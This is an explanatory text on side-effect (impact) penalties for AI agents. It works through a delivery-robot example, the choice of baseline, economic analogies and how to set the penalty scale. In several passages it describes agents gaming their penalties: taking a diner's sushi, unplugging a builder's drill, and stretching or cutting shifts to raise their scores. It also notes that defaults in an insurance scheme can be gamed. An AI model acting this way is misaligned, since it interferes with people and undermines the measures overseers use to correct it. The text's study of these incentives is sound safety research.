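Besides using the deviation measure to set which changes count, a designer has to choose a baseline to measure those changes from. In the apartment building so far, an hour without trips was the obvious baseline, because only the robot changed anything in the corridor. Real corridors also have builders, children and other people's deliveries, so the designer has to decide whether to penalize the robot for changes it had no part in.

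### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The agent pays for every later difference, whoever caused it.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The penalty applies only to differences that the agent's actions caused, but it continues for as long as those differences last.

The stepwise baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its latest one. The agent is penalized once for what each action changes.

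Suppose the robot begins a ten-hour shift in a quiet building. In the first hour, it leaves a crate in the corridor, which costs the residents 2 dollars an hour for the rest of the shift. In the second hour, a builder drills into a wall, which costs them another 30 dollars. If the deviation measure is harm in dollars and λ is 1, the robot's penalty depends on the baseline as follows.

| Baseline | Charge for the crate | Charge for the drilling |
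|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 2 an hour, 20 in all | 30 |
| Inaction | 2 an hour, 20 in all | 0 |
| Stepwise | 2, in the first hour only | 0 |

The stepwise charge for the crate is too low because the crate is already part of the baseline in the second hour. Harm that arrives late can escape the charge entirely. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent drops a vase from a tall building, a broken vase is the default outcome by the time it hits the ground. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which a model of the environment predicts what would happen from both the actual state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing more. The agent then pays for the difference between the two predictions. A designer who added up the predicted harm from the crate over the whole shift would charge all 20 dollars in the first hour.

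According to Turner and colleagues, each baseline fits a different view of how people manage their surroundings. The starting state suits surroundings that people have already arranged as they want. The inaction baseline suits those where people have started processes that they want to continue undisturbed. The stepwise baseline suits those where people keep adjusting to what the agent does, as when a resident moves her bicycle after the robot changes its route.

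### Taking the sushi away

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the main fault of the starting-state baseline in a grid world modeled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves one square along the belt after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats it if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it needs the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt on the way.

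With the starting-state baseline, agents under relative reachability or AUP took the dish. Once the person has eaten it, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the dish exists, and is penalised as if the agent had caused this loss. On a scale where 0 means interference and 1 means the desired behaviour, both penalised agents scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. The penalty therefore caused interference that was mostly absent without it. With the inaction or stepwise baseline, the penalised agents almost always left the dish alone.

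Unreachability passed the test with all three baselines, but its success with the starting state is not a reason to choose that combination. The dish moves whatever the agent does, so the agent can never restore the starting state, and its penalty stays at the maximum of 1, as it did on both routes in the Box world.

Turner and colleagues found the same fault in Interference, their world with the moving pallet. Of the seven agents they tested, including a standard one with no penalty, only AUP with a starting-state baseline stopped the pallet.

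In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues repeated the sushi test with their reward for keeping future tasks achievable. This time, the agent had to take a longer route to interfere, and it did so once an episode on average. The interference stopped when they added a baseline policy, a default course of action such as doing nothing, so that the agent gained nothing by preserving tasks that would have become impossible anyway. When they estimated the reward with a small neural network instead of calculating it exactly, adding the baseline reduced the interference rate from 0.64 to 0.05 an episode.

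The same paper formally defines an interference incentive. An agent has one if, when the task reward is removed and only the term meant to prevent side effects remains, some other behaviour earns more than the baseline policy. In the paper's smallest example, the world has two states and moves permanently from the first to the second unless the agent holds it in the first. With a discount factor of 0.99, the unmodified reward makes holding it there worthwhile unless future tasks in the second state are at least 100 times as likely as tasks in the first. Without a baseline policy, therefore, an agent that values its options will usually try to prevent irreversible changes, even those that would happen without it.

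### Paying for everyone's pollution

Some economists have recommended charging people for changes they didn't cause. Kathleen Segerson (1988) considered pollution that a regulator can measure in a river but cannot trace to particular farms. Under her ambient charge, every polluter pays according to the total pollution in the river, whoever put it there, and receives money if the total falls below a cut-off. Each polluter faces the full marginal damage rather than a share of it.

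The full charge matters because a partial charge deters too little. Suppose two operators with separate customers each run a delivery robot in the building, and a meter records the total disturbance but not which robot caused it. If each operator pays 4 dollars for every trip either robot makes, an extra trip costs its operator 4 dollars, and each robot makes six trips. If the operators split the bill equally, an extra trip costs its operator only 2 dollars, and each robot makes eight.

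The drawback is that the operators pay for the harm twice over. Twelve trips do 48 dollars' worth of harm, and each operator pays 48. With a cut-off of twelve trips, both bills would be zero, and both robots would still stop at six. (An impact penalty has no such drawback, since no money changes hands.)

A starting-state baseline amounts to an ambient charge on one agent. An ambient charge works when those who pay it control only their own contribution, which is a poor assumption for a capable agent. A farmer in Segerson's scheme can lower total pollution only by polluting less, unless he blocks his neighbour's drain. The robot in the corridor can lower its charge by making fewer trips or by unplugging the builder's drill, and unplugging the drill saves it 30 dollars.

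### Why a fixed baseline changes no choice

Segerson's cut-off changed the size of the bills but not the number of trips. The same is true of baselines in general, under one condition. Write V(a) for the value of action a to the operator, H(a) for the harm in the world after that action, and B for the harm in the baseline. The agent's reward is

V(a) − λ × (H(a) − B) = V(a) − λ × H(a) + λ × B

To choose between a and another action c, the agent compares the two rewards:

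V(a) − V(c) − λ × (H(a) − H(c))

The baseline B cancels out as long as the agent cannot affect it, even if B varies from hour to hour or depends on chance. It then raises or lowers the agent's score without changing which action scores highest.

The result depends on giving the agent full credit when it leaves the world better than the baseline. Relative reachability gives no credit for gains, and AUP penalises them. The result is therefore compatible with the sushi experiment, where switching the baseline between the starting state and the course of events without the agent changed the agent's behaviour, even though the agent controls neither.

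A simplified version of the restaurant shows the difference. Suppose half the states the agent could reach at the start include the dish, and the agent can no longer reach any of them if the person eats it.

| Baseline and treatment of gains | Charge if the agent leaves the dish | Charge if it takes the dish | Saving from taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state, losses only | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
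| Starting state, credit for gains | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Inaction, credit for gains | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Inaction, losses only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction, all changes | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

If the agent gets credit for gains, it takes the dish under either baseline, as the derivation predicts. The inaction baseline protects the diner only if the agent gets no credit for gains.

Whether the designer should refuse to give the robot credit for preventing harm depends on how good the deviation measure is. Preventing real harm deserves credit, but here the measure counts somebody's lunch as a loss. The designer would not need to refuse credit if the measure tracked everyone's welfare. Suppose the drilling costs the neighbours 30 dollars and is worth 50 dollars to the woman having her kitchen fitted. Unplugging the drill would then reduce welfare by 20 dollars, so a robot credited in full for gains and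 charged in full for losses would leave it plugged in.

### Four cases in which the baseline matters

The first two exceptions to the result appeared in the restaurant example, where gains either earn no credit or are penalized as much as losses. Both also change how many trips the delivery robot makes. Suppose the robot is introduced in three buildings. Nobody delivered parcels in the first before. A porter with an equally noisy trolley made ten trips an hour in the second and twelve in the third, and the designer uses the porter's total as the baseline. The measure counts trips, and λ is 4.

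| Treatment of trips below the baseline | Baseline 0 | Baseline 10 | Baseline 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit of 4 each | 6 trips | 6 trips | 6 trips |
| No credit | 6 trips | 10 trips | 10 trips |
| Charge of 4 each | 6 trips | 10 trips | 12 trips |

If the robot gets no credit, it can make as many trips as the porter for free, so it has no reason to stop at six. If it pays for making fewer trips as well as more, it copies the porter even where he made too many. In the third building, the eleventh and twelfth trips have negative value for the operator, and the robot makes them only to avoid the charge. The net benefit there falls from 18 dollars an hour with six trips to zero.

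In the third exception, the agent's own actions move the baseline. Suppose the designer uses the robot's trips in the previous hour as the baseline for the current one and gives credit for trips below it. An extra trip costs 4 dollars in the current hour, but it raises the next hour's baseline, which returns the 4 dollars. Over a whole shift, the charges and credits cancel except for the difference between the last hour's trips and the first hour's baseline. The robot therefore makes ten trips in every hour but the last, when it makes six. Regulators create the same problem when they give a factory next year's free pollution permits in proportion to this year's emissions.

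The stepwise baseline also moves with the agent's actions, but it does not have this fault. The robot compares each trip with doing nothing at that moment, so every trip still costs 4 dollars. However, the agent stops paying for lasting changes once the baseline has shifted to include them, which affects whether it has any reason to undo them.

The fourth exception arises when the agent can choose whether to take part, because a constant cancels only if the agent receives it whatever it does. If the robot can end its shift early and receive no further rewards or penalties, a constant in every hour affects how long it stays. With the starting-state baseline, the most it can earn in the hour of the drilling is 18 − 30 = −12, so it ends its shift, although its deliveries would still have produced a net benefit of 18. With a baseline of ten trips and credit for gains, it earns 40 an hour for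 standing still, so it has a reason to prolong the shift when there is nothing to deliver.

### Paying for one's presence

The inaction baseline resembles one used in the economics of public decisions. Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973) looked for payments that would give people a reason to report honestly how much they value something. In a Groves mechanism, each person receives the total value of the outcome to everybody else, minus a term that the person cannot influence. In Clarke's version, that term is the most value the others could have had without the person. Each person therefore pays an amount equal to the loss their presence causes others.

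Suppose the robot and a resident with a pram both want the lift at nine o'clock. It is worth 7 dollars to the robot's operator and 5 to the resident. The robot gets the lift, and its operator pays 5 dollars because the resident would otherwise have had it. Exaggerating the lift's value wouldn't change that price. It could change who gets the lift only if the lift were worth less than 5 dollars to the operator, and he would then pay more than it was worth to him. Clarke's term is a baseline in the sense of the derivation above, since it determines how much each person pays while keeping honest reporting the best choice.

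Researchers on groups of learning agents arrived at a similar formula. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed difference rewards around 2000:

reward for agent i = result for the group − result if agent i had taken a default action instead

The default action is fixed, and the other agents' actions are the same in both terms, so the second term does not depend on what agent i does. Subtracting it therefore leaves the agent's best action the same as if it had received the whole group's result. But if 50 robots share the building, the total disturbance rises and falls for reasons unrelated to any one robot, so the total gives a robot little information about whether its own detour helped. Subtracting the second term removes most of that noise, which can help an agent find its best action even though it doesn't change which action is best. This is an argument against using Segerson's undivided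 total as a training signal.

*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes counterfactual baselines that hold the other agents fixed and average over the actions the agent might have taken under its current policy. For a single agent, subtracting a quantity that depends only on the state doesn't change the expected direction of learning. That guarantee doesn't extend to impact penalties. A learning algorithm subtracts such a baseline only when evaluating the current action, whereas a penalty's baseline is part of the reward, and an agent that can influence future states can influence its future baselines.

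Clarke compares the actual world with one in which the person is absent, but an agent that does nothing is still present. If the robot stands motionless in the corridor, people have to squeeze past it. The inaction baseline does not penalize this obstruction, since the robot would also have been standing there if it had done nothing. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) avoided the problem by comparing the actual world with one in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. To define that event precisely, they imagined an activation signal that travels along a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it.

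In Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, the AI does not start, and people who press the button and see nothing happen will probably press it again. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested sealing the AI in a box where nobody can see whether it is running, so that people behave the same way in both cases. That is feasible for a system that only calculates, but not for a robot in a corridor, because residents will notice whether it is there.

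### The baseline as an entitlement

A baseline also settles who has a right to what. With a baseline of no trips, the residents are entitled to quiet, and the operator has to pay for every disturbance. With a baseline of ten trips and credit for gains, the operator is entitled to the old level of noise, and somebody has to pay him to reduce it. Economists call the first arrangement a tax and the second an abatement subsidy. Both put a price of 4 dollars on another trip, in the first case as a payment and in the second as a payment forgone. (Coase's bargaining also starts from one entitlement or the other.)

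The robot makes six trips under either arrangement, but the number of robots differs. William Baumol and Wallace Oates made this point about polluting firms in *The Theory of Environmental Policy*. A tax makes a polluting business less profitable and a subsidy makes it more profitable, so the subsidy attracts new firms. The industry may then pollute more than it would with no policy, even though each firm pollutes less.

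Suppose three operators are each considering a robot for a different building. The buildings are like the one in the example, but the robots cost 10, 55 and 55 dollars an hour to run, regardless of the number of trips. Before running costs, each operator would earn 50 dollars an hour from deliveries with no charge, 18 with a tax of 4 dollars a trip, and 58 with a subsidy of 4 dollars for each trip below ten.

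| Policy | Robots in service | Trips an hour | Harm | Net benefit after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 1 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Tax | 1 | 6 | 24 | 8 |
| Subsidy for operators with a robot | 3 | 18 | 72 | −66 |

The subsidy brings two robots into service that nobody would otherwise have bought, and total harm rises from 40 to 72 dollars. This happens because only operators with a robot can collect the subsidy. If every potential operator received 40 dollars an hour for making no trips, with or without a robot, nobody would buy the two expensive robots. Running one would bring in 58 − 55 = 3 dollars, compared with 40 for going without.

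For an impact penalty, the lesson applies mainly to people who compare systems by their penalised scores. A robot scores 58 in a building with a noisy past and a generous baseline but 18 in a quiet building, though it does six trips' worth of good and harm in each. An operator who uses those scores to decide where to send more robots will send them to the wrong place.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

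Two of the three baselines assume the agent can do nothing, which would be disastrous in some jobs. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where inaction would probably cause a crash. The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, because it assumes inaction afresh at every step, but the inaction baseline also fails if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

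Krakovna and colleagues had already noted this consequence in their relative reachability paper. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes, so an agent that spills coffee in the car incurs no penalty, because the coffee would have ended up on the floor anyway. Much depends on how gains are treated, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose spilled coffee costs 5 dollars and a crash costs 1,000, the baseline is a crash, and λ is 1.

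| Treatment of gains | Charge for careful driving | Charge for spilling the coffee | Charge for crashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for gains | −1,000 | −995 | 0 |
| Losses only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All changes | 1,000 | 995 | 0 |

If the agent gets credit for gains, the baseline is absurd but harmless, as the derivation implies, and the agent still has 5 dollars' worth of reason to look after the coffee. If it is charged only for losses, it has no reason to avoid either accident. Charging it for all changes is worst, because crashing is what happens if the agent does nothing and so carries the smallest charge. Only the task reward then keeps the car on the road. An agent charged for every gain over inaction will accept whatever inaction leads to, which is why AUP left its off switch alone.

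Researchers disagree about what the baseline should be in such cases. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy, one that harms neither the environment nor the system. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues say it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent didn't cause it. Each side has a point. If the delivery robot's baseline were a helpful robot that cleared every blocked stairwell, the delivery robot would pay 5 dollars for each one it passed without clearing. Some designers may want to impose such a duty to rescue, but it goes beyond putting a price on harm. A car is different because the agent accepted responsibility for steering when it took over. The sensible default is ordinary competent driving, and Krakovna and colleagues suggested following the road. They added that such a baseline is hard to define independently of the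 task, and Lindner and colleagues describe safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem.

More recent work tends to name a specific alternative to each action. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes an insurance contract under which a software agent pays a toll for every action with outside consequences. The toll is the risk of the action minus the risk of a safe default, or zero if the difference is negative. The default is the least committing action that serves the same intention. For sending an email, it could be saving a draft, and for deleting a database table, it could be recording the proposed change without carrying it out. Such a default suits language-model agents better than bare inaction because the comparison isolates the risky part of the action. The contract is still a mathematical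 proposal in a working paper, and somebody has to write the list of defaults.

The contract fixes the defaults in advance so that an operator can't change them to lower the toll. If an action risks 100 dollars of loss and its default risks nothing, the toll is 100 dollars. An operator who could choose the default after seeing the toll would pick one that risked 90 dollars and pay 10. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) lists this among five ways to cheat the scheme. Another arises if the contract treats a failed action as the safe default, because the toll is then zero and an unreliable model looks safe. In one set of runs, the model Kimi-K2.5 produced instructions in an invalid format about 36% of the time, so the system never carried them out. Chen proposes sending failures to a person and charging a fee for each one.

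The baseline can also be what a person would decide or what is current practice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a proposal by Kosoy to use the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes an action in proportion to its harm rate, measured against a reference action that the designer specifies or a baseline policy selects. For example, surgery may leave some early-stage patients worse off than a less invasive treatment would have. These baselines require good information about what the person would have done, and an agent that works alongside that person may gradually change what they would do.

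### When every action looks large

The inaction baseline also fails when small causes have large effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice, partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. The result is enormously different from a world without the AI, but nobody would call making breakfast a high-impact action.

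Weather, traffic and markets are also chaotic. Lindner and colleagues explain that in such environments an agent incurs a large penalty for almost anything it does. If the penalty weight λ is high, the agent does nothing. If λ is low enough to let it act, the penalty may no longer prevent real damage. The problem is worse for more capable agents, because they can predict more of the consequences of their actions. It is less serious when only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have chaotic effects, because the agent can avoid those actions and still move around.

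Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing probabilities instead of single courses of events. Suppose Alice wins half the time after either breakfast, and the outcomes in the two worlds are unrelated. Comparing one actual world with one imagined world would show a different winner half the time, but Alice's probability of winning is 1/2 in both cases, so comparing probabilities gives no penalty. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, likewise recommends counting only the impact that the agent's model can predict.

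Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world by many coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, rather than by the position of every atom. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any combination of these variables' values. They hoped that with millions or billions of variables, a powerful AI could not do anything drastic without disturbing some of them. Lindner and colleagues object that coarse variables still register chaotic effects, since the weather is visible at any scale, and that an advanced system might change how it represents the world. Using probabilities helps with the first objection, but in 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no concrete penalty that did so.

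*Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) defines the effect of an action as the expected future events under that action minus those under a reference, with the same policy afterwards. Events that the action makes more likely get a positive weight, those it makes less likely get a negative weight, and those it leaves equally likely cancel. The calculation does not depend on any particular reward, so a designer could then put a price on the events that matter.

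But averages can hide an agent's effects, as an example in Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper shows. A person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The robot should neither stop the person nor break the vase itself. If it instead protects the vase from the person every day but smashes it on one day in ten, the probability of a broken vase is still 10%, so a penalty on changes in probability is zero. Krakovna and colleagues therefore want to compare the agent's effects with what would have happened on that day. In a simulator, this means running both versions with the same random numbers. They say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator, and in a chaotic environment the same-day comparison brings back the breakfast problem.

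A designer can combine the two methods by holding fixed the events that people would attribute to someone else, such as a visitor entering the room, and averaging over the rest. Deciding which events to hold fixed is a judgement about responsibility, similar to a court's decision about who caused an accident.

### A procedure for choosing

1. List what else changes in the agent's surroundings. If nothing does, the starting state and the inaction baseline coincide, and the starting state is simpler because it needs no model of what would have happened.
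2. If other people or processes cause changes that the agent could prevent, rule out the starting state, unless the deviation measure is good enough that preventing those changes would be welcome.
3. Work out what doing nothing leads to at each stage of the job. Where the result is harmful, name a specific default, such as staying in lane or saving a draft, and fix it before the agent or its operator can see the charge.
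4. Decide how to treat gains. If the measure tracks harm well, give full credit and spend the remaining effort on the measure, since the level of the baseline then hardly matters. If it is a crude measure of change, withhold the credit and choose the level with care.
5. Choose between the inaction and stepwise baselines according to whether the agent ought to undo its own changes.
6. Check whether the agent can end or prolong its task. If it can, make sure that the score for an hour in which it does neither good nor harm is zero.
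7. In a chaotic environment, compare the probabilities of coarse outcomes, and hold fixed the events for which other people are responsible.
8. Remove the task reward in a simulation and watch what the agent does. If it departs from the default course, it has an interference incentive, and the baseline or the treatment of gains needs another look.

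## Setting the penalty scale from the size of the harm

Once the designer has a deviation measure and a baseline, only the penalty scale λ remains to be set. Under Pigou's rule, λ should equal the marginal harm at the level of activity that is best overall, in units of task reward. For the delivery robot, that is 4 dollars a trip.

Every trip in the building does the same harm, so the designer can set λ from the residents' figure without knowing what the deliveries are worth. When the harm of a trip depends on how many others there are, the designer has to know both. The rule also assumes that the measure registers every trip. If it misses some, λ has to be higher.

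### Converting units and valuing harm

λ does two jobs that are easy to confuse:

λ = (task reward per dollar) × (dollars of harm per unit of measured deviation)

Suppose the robot earns 5 points for each dollar's worth of deliveries, and the deviation measure counts the seconds the robot blocks the corridor. A trip blocks the corridor for 40 seconds and costs the residents 4 dollars, or 10 cents a second. λ is then 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 points a second, so the penalty for a trip is 20 points, equivalent to 4 dollars. The 10 cents reflects a judgement about how much the residents' peace matters, while the 5 just converts dollars to points.

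Turner and colleagues prove a version of the bookkeeping rule for AUP. Multiplying the task reward and λ by the same positive number leaves the agent's best behaviour unchanged. Designers often shrink rewards to make training more stable, so they need to shrink λ by the same factor. If one divides the delivery robot's reward by 50, λ should fall from 4 to 0.08. If λ stays at 4, each trip carries a charge equivalent to 200 dollars and the robot never moves.

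The values of λ in different papers are a poor guide to how cautious their agents are, because the effect of λ depends on the quantity it multiplies and the size of the task reward. In Turner and colleagues' tests, λ was 0.67 for AUP and 0.2 for relative reachability, but it multiplied a different quantity in each. Krakovna and colleagues tried values of λ up to 300, in worlds where the reward for finishing the task was 50 instead of 1.

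When the task reward has no natural unit, the designer can set λ, the penalty per unit of harm, by asking how much damage the task would justify. If finishing the task earns 50 points and justifies breaking at most two vases, λ is 25 points per vase.

### The cost of a wrong λ

With a charge of λ a trip, the delivery robot makes 10 − λ trips, as long as λ is no more than 10.

| λ | Trips an hour | Net benefit | Loss compared with λ = 4 |
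|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Up to a λ of 10, the loss is half the square of the error in λ. At λ = 2, the robot makes two trips too many. The shortfall between a trip's value and its 4-dollar cost grows from almost nothing at the start of the seventh trip to 2 dollars at the end of the eighth. It averages 1 dollar per trip over the two trips, so the loss is 2 dollars. Doubling the error doubles both the number of wrong trips and the average loss on each, so the total loss quadruples.

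A rough figure is therefore much better than none. Any λ between $0 and $8 beats having no penalty, which fits Pigou's claim that a range of tax rates would be useful. The first dollar of λ adds $3.50 to the net benefit, while raising it from $3 to $4 adds only $0.50. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which models firms that replace workers with AI, reaches the same conclusion for a tax on automation. In its model, the welfare loss grows with the square of the gap between private and social cost, so even an imprecise tax brings a large initial gain.

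The loss from an error in λ depends on how quickly the operator's successive deliveries fall in value. If they fell by 50 cents instead of a dollar, each dollar of error would change the number of trips by two instead of one, and the loss would double.

When the agent faces a single yes-or-no choice, the loss from a wrong λ no longer grows with the square of the error. Suppose a shortcut saves the operator 3 dollars but breaks a vase worth 50. The right λ is 50 dollars a vase, but any λ above 3 stops the agent from taking the shortcut. Setting λ to 10 therefore causes no loss, but at 2 the agent breaks the vase, for a net loss of 47 dollars.

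The case is harder when all deliveries are equally urgent. Suppose each trip is worth 5 dollars, the robot can make at most ten an hour, and the harm of another trip rises with the number already made, so that x trips do x²/2 dollars of harm. Five trips would be best, with a net benefit of 25 − 12.50 = 12.50 dollars. With any λ below 5, the robot makes ten trips, which are worth 50 dollars and do 50 dollars of harm. With any λ above 5, it makes none. Pigou's rule sets λ at exactly 5, which leaves the robot indifferent between every number of trips from zero to ten. Since no λ reliably makes the robot stop at five, the designer has to change the deviation measure. If the penalty equals the harm, x²/2, each trip adds more to the penalty than the last, and the robot stops at five.

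### Grid search

Krakovna and colleagues chose λ using a hidden performance score, which represented the designer's true preferences about both whether the agent did the task and whether it did so safely.

Each value they tried was about three times the one before. A search over the same values in the apartment building would return a λ of 3, with a net benefit of 17.50 dollars, so the coarse grid costs only 50 cents. But the searcher has to enter the harm of a trip, 4 dollars, to calculate the net benefit, and anyone who knows that figure can skip the search. If the searcher believes the harm is 1 dollar, the search will return a λ of 1, and the true net benefit will be 13.50 dollars.

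Grid search is useful for the unit conversion. Nobody can say offhand how many points an agent should lose for a tenth of relative reachability, but a designer who knows that pushing a box into a corner is bad can find out by experiment which values of λ prevent it. The result is useful outside the test only if a tenth of relative reachability represents about the same amount of harm there. Using a known score was legitimate for Krakovna and colleagues because they were comparing penalties.

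### Lowering λ until the agent acts

A designer without such a score can start with a λ so high that the agent does nothing and reduce it until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues tentatively suggest this to lower the risk of releasing an agent that is not conservative enough. In their world with the crate, small values of λ led to side effects.

The robot in the apartment building starts to move when λ falls just below 10. At a λ of 9, it makes one trip an hour, for a net benefit of 5.50. If the designer stops there, the robot is safe but provides less than a third of the available benefit. To keep lowering λ until the robot behaves as desired, the designer needs to know how many trips are desirable, which again depends on the harm.

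Lindner and colleagues raise a more serious problem. With a fixed step size, λ may jump from a value that leads to inaction to one that leads to unsafe behaviour. They also cite Armstrong and Levinstein's observation that the useful range of λ can be very small and hard to find safely. For example, an agent might earn 50 points for finishing a job that unavoidably causes 8 units of change. The direct route also breaks a vase, which adds 1 unit, and going round the vase reduces the score by 5 points.

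- Careful route: 45 − 8λ
- Direct route: 50 − 9λ
- Doing nothing: 0

The robot takes the careful route only if λ is between 5 and about 5.6. A designer who starts at 10 and lowers λ in steps of 2 sees the robot stand still at 10, 8 and 6, then break the vase at 4.

Smaller steps would help, but the range of workable λ is narrow because the measure gives so much weight to changes that the job requires. If the unavoidable change counted for 1 unit instead of 8, every λ between 5 and 45 would work. Difficulty in finding a good λ therefore often comes from a poor deviation measure.

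### AUP's normalising term

Turner and colleagues tried to make λ easier to choose by dividing the AUP penalty by a second quantity:

charge = λ × (total change in the values of the auxiliary goals) / (total value of those goals if the agent does nothing)

The fraction has no units, so a designer can generate auxiliary goals at random without worrying about their scale. Losing all ability to pursue them makes the fraction 1, so λ is the penalty for that total loss.

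In their test worlds, finishing the task ends the episode. The agent can then pursue no other goal, so the fraction is 1 and finishing pays 1 − λ. At the default λ of 0.67, that leaves 0.33. When λ exceeds 1, finishing costs more than it earns, and the agent never finishes. This gives the designer a ceiling that holds in every world where the task pays 1 and ends the episode, even though the worlds and the random goals differ. (If the task paid 50, the ceiling would be 50.)

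The model-free version of AUP and the version with a starting-state baseline left the off switch alone only when λ was above 1, which is over that ceiling. No single λ could have made either version both leave the switch alone and complete tasks in the other worlds.

The ceiling does not reflect the size of the harm, and the division can distort the penalty. If breaking a vase lowers the total value of the auxiliary goals by 1, the penalty is λ/100 in a bare room where that total is 100, and λ/1,000 in a well-equipped workshop where it is 1,000. The vase is worth the same to its owner in both places, but the penalty is a tenth as large in the workshop because the robot has more options there.

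Turner and colleagues also let the designer divide each action's penalty by the penalty for some mild action. This is closer to a Pigouvian tax, because λ becomes the price of the mild action. If the measure tracks harm, and the designer picks a mild action that does 10 cents' worth of harm and sets λ to 10 cents, every other action is priced in proportion to its harm.

### Doubt about the reward

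Turner and colleagues interpret λ differently. They write that, "loosely speaking", it can express how far the designer believes the task reward might be misspecified. They picture a designer who writes a reward, watches the agent, and corrects the reward after mistakes. Meanwhile, a penalty keeps the agent from doing anything that would make the correction useless. On this reading, a designer who trusts the reward less should choose a higher λ.

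The two readings give different values of λ for an operator who knows exactly what his robot does to the residents and doesn't mind. He has no doubt about his reward, so he has no reason to set λ above zero, but the Pigouvian value is still 4.

They also differ when the designer is uncertain about the size of the harm. Suppose a trip costs the residents either 2 or 6 dollars, with equal probability. The expected harm of x trips is 4x, the same as if the designer knew that each trip cost 4 dollars, so the best λ is still 4, and more uncertainty around the same average doesn't raise it.

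Doubt does matter when it changes the expected harm. Suppose the designer thinks that a trip costs 1 dollar, but sees a one-in-ten chance that somebody on the corridor is recovering from surgery, in which case it costs 31 dollars. The expected harm is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 31 = 4 dollars, so a small doubt quadruples the right λ because the possible harm is large. The same one-in-ten doubt about a robot that waters plants might justify a λ of only a few cents, so a designer who considered only the probability would be wrong to give both robots the same λ.

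Sometimes the doubt is about the task. Suppose there is one chance in four that the parcels are worthless junk mail, and the harm is certainly 4. The expected value of another trip is then 3/4 of 10 − x. This falls to 4 at 4.67 trips, so λ has to be 5.33 to stop the robot there. In general, the designer divides the harm by the probability that the deliveries have value to get λ. This fits Turner and colleagues' reading well. But if the doubt is whether some parcels contain urgent medicine worth more than the reward assigns them, the same reasoning lowers λ. Doubt can therefore raise or lower λ, and the designer has to judge which way the reward is likely to be wrong.

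The case for raising λ with doubt is strongest for irreversible changes, which are what Turner and colleagues had in mind. Suppose scrapping a machine saves a company 3 dollars now but would lose it 20 if it later needed the machine. Scrapping is worthwhile if the chance of needing the machine is 10%, since the expected harm is 2 dollars, but not if the chance is 20%, which raises the expected harm to 4 dollars. Here λ should rise with the designer's doubt because the harm is the loss of the chance to correct a mistake, and a Pigouvian would count that loss along with the others.

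Lindner and colleagues mention two other interpretations of the penalty. In a Bayesian interpretation, it represents prior knowledge, and λ controls how far the agent may depart from that knowledge. In the other, λ is the shadow price of a limit the designer has set on impact.

### Many copies of one agent

A penalty that suits one robot can be far too low for a fleet. Suppose nine buildings like the one in the example face a shared courtyard, and each has its own robot. In this case the robots disturb no one inside the buildings, but the people around the courtyard hear all nine. The courtyard becomes unpleasant only when traffic is heavy, so harm grows faster than the number of trips, and X trips an hour across all nine robots do X²/18 dollars of harm. One more trip adds about X/9 dollars.

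A designer who tests one robot alone will find it nearly harmless. At the best level of nine trips, the robot does 4.50 dollars of harm an hour and the marginal harm is 1 dollar, so λ is 1. With all nine robots running, the best level is five trips each, and the marginal harm at 45 total trips is 5 dollars.

| How the designer sets λ | λ | Total trips | Value | Harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
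| No penalty | 0 | 90 | 450 | 450 | 0 |
| Marginal harm of one robot alone | 1 | 81 | 445.50 | 364.50 | 81 |
| Average harm of the fleet | 3.33 | 60 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Marginal harm of the fleet | 5 | 45 | 337.50 | 112.50 | 225 |

The single-robot test correctly measured the harm at nine trips an hour, but the fleet makes 81 trips an hour at the same penalty. Each robot's behaviour looks much the same in both cases, so the designer can't detect the greater harm from any one robot's record.

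In the third row, the designer compromises by setting the penalty at the total harm divided by the number of trips. This penalty is too low because an extra trip also makes the other trips more annoying. At the best level, the average harm of a trip is 2.50 dollars and the marginal harm is 5 dollars. The correct penalty is the marginal harm, so the penalties add up to 225 dollars an hour, twice the harm that the robots do.

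*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) divides a joint penalty between robots that cause little or no harm when each acts alone but do cause harm together, such as warehouse robots moving boxes of different sizes. Its method uses counterfactual scenarios to estimate each robot's share of the blame and splits the penalty accordingly. Unlike an undivided penalty, this shows each robot which of its actions contributed to the harm. But if the shares add up to the harm and are proportional to the number of trips, the penalty for the nine delivery robots is 2.50 a trip at the best level, half of what it should be.

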